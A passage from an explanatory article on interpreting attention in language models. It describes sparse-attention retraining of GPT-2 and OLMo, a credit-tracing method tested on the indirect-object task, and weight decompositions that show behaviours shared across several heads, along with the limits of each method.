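|---|---|---|
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss (reached to within 0.01) | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Length of training texts, in tokens | 64 | 512 |
| Connections still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |

In GPT-2, this leaves fewer than ten connections per head in a 64-token text. OLMo also kept most of its performance on the benchmarks the researchers checked.

They then looked for the smallest set of heads that could account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer with all the others frozen. On a task that required copying a sequence of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads, compared with 61 for the original. Across several tasks and both models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

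Attribution graphs also became simpler. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the link from "large" to "small" in the sparse GPT-2, compared with more than 40 in the original. Features for "opposite" and "large" contributed to the keys, while features for bracketed words contributed most to the queries. Draye and colleagues consider this consistent with the French example in Haiku, although there the "opposite" features acted on the query side. The causal mask allows both arrangements, because "opposite" comes before "large" and the state at "large" can already contain information about it.

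A closed gate doesn't completely remove a token's influence. Like a mask applied after the softmax, it acts when the token's score has already affected the other tokens' weights. The small circuits also show only that the retrained model can do the task with few connections. The original model may have used another method, so explaining it still requires testing it directly.

### Following credit through queries, keys and values

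ALTI-Logit gives a word no credit for directing a head's attention to another word. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, address this by passing credit backwards through the network, including through the scores:

1. Calculate how much each head and MLP adds directly to the logit of the chosen word.
2. Divide a head's credit among the positions it read, according to what each contributed to its output.
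3. Split each position's credit equally between the query, the key and the value, and divide each third among the earlier components that produced it.
4. Repeat until all the credit reaches the input words.

The procedure takes one forward pass and changes nothing inside the model. Chen and colleagues checked it on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, where path patching had already shown how the main heads connect. In that task, some heads copy the right name, and others reduce the copying heads' attention to the repeated name. When the procedure ranked influences on the copying heads, this second group typically came first on the query side but only tenth on the key side. This agrees with the known circuit, in which the second group acts on the copying heads' queries.

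The method also detects that the second "John" counts against predicting "John". When Chen and colleagues traced credit for the repeated name instead of the right answer, the second occurrence got 7.3% of the positive credit and the first got 22.2%. In control sentences with no repeated name, a name in the later position got 23.9% of the positive credit for the prediction of that name.

They also ran a broader test on Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, removing what single components sent to later layers. Within each layer, their scores for how strongly components interact had a rank correlation of between 0.72 and 0.96 with the damage the removal caused.

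Credit can still differ from causal effect. First-layer components got high credit on every prompt, whether or not it contained the task, but the components found by path patching appeared much less often in the control sentences. The researchers needed those controls to tell the two groups apart, and not every task has a suitable control. The rule for dividing credit may contribute to the problem, because a component earns credit for adding to a score even if it adds the same amount at every position, which leaves the weights unchanged. The equal split between query, key and value is also a choice, not something the model determines.

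### Computations spread over several heads

These methods mostly treat the head as the unit of analysis, but heads and behaviours don't correspond one to one. The Haiku head that joins the parts of a year also joins the parts of long words and attends from one line break to another. Several heads can also share one behaviour.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, looked for such sharing in a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into many simple components, trained so that only a few are necessary for any one text and any combination of the others can be removed without much change to the output. Each query or key component can span all the heads in a layer. A head's score is then a sum of terms, one for each pair of a query component and a key component. Each term includes the RoPE rotation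 for the distance between the two positions, so the sum accounts for position, where Kamath and colleagues had left a gap.

In the second layer, one head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and several others also attend to recent tokens. The researchers traced this behaviour to one pair of components. Both are active on more than 96% of tokens, and they interact most strongly at short distances. Removing the pair's query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query component made hardly any difference.

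The same component of the query weights also interacts with a key component for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair makes one head attend to these marks far back in the text and makes other heads attend to nearby ones. The query component therefore supports two behaviours, each in several heads.

Luger and colleagues wrote a month later that they suspected some features are spread across several heads, but knew of no confirmed example in a real large language model. They are looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head and becomes clear only when several are considered together. The previous-token case doesn't clearly meet that standard, because its main head is easy to interpret alone and the model is tiny.

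*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applies a similar decomposition to an induction head that attends from a repeated "John" to "went". A query component for names and a key component for tokens that follow a name contribute strongly to the attention score, and removing them suppresses the attention. But the key component would match the word after any name. Unless other components identify "John" in particular, these two explain why the head attends to a word after a name, but not why it attends to "went" rather than a word after a different name.
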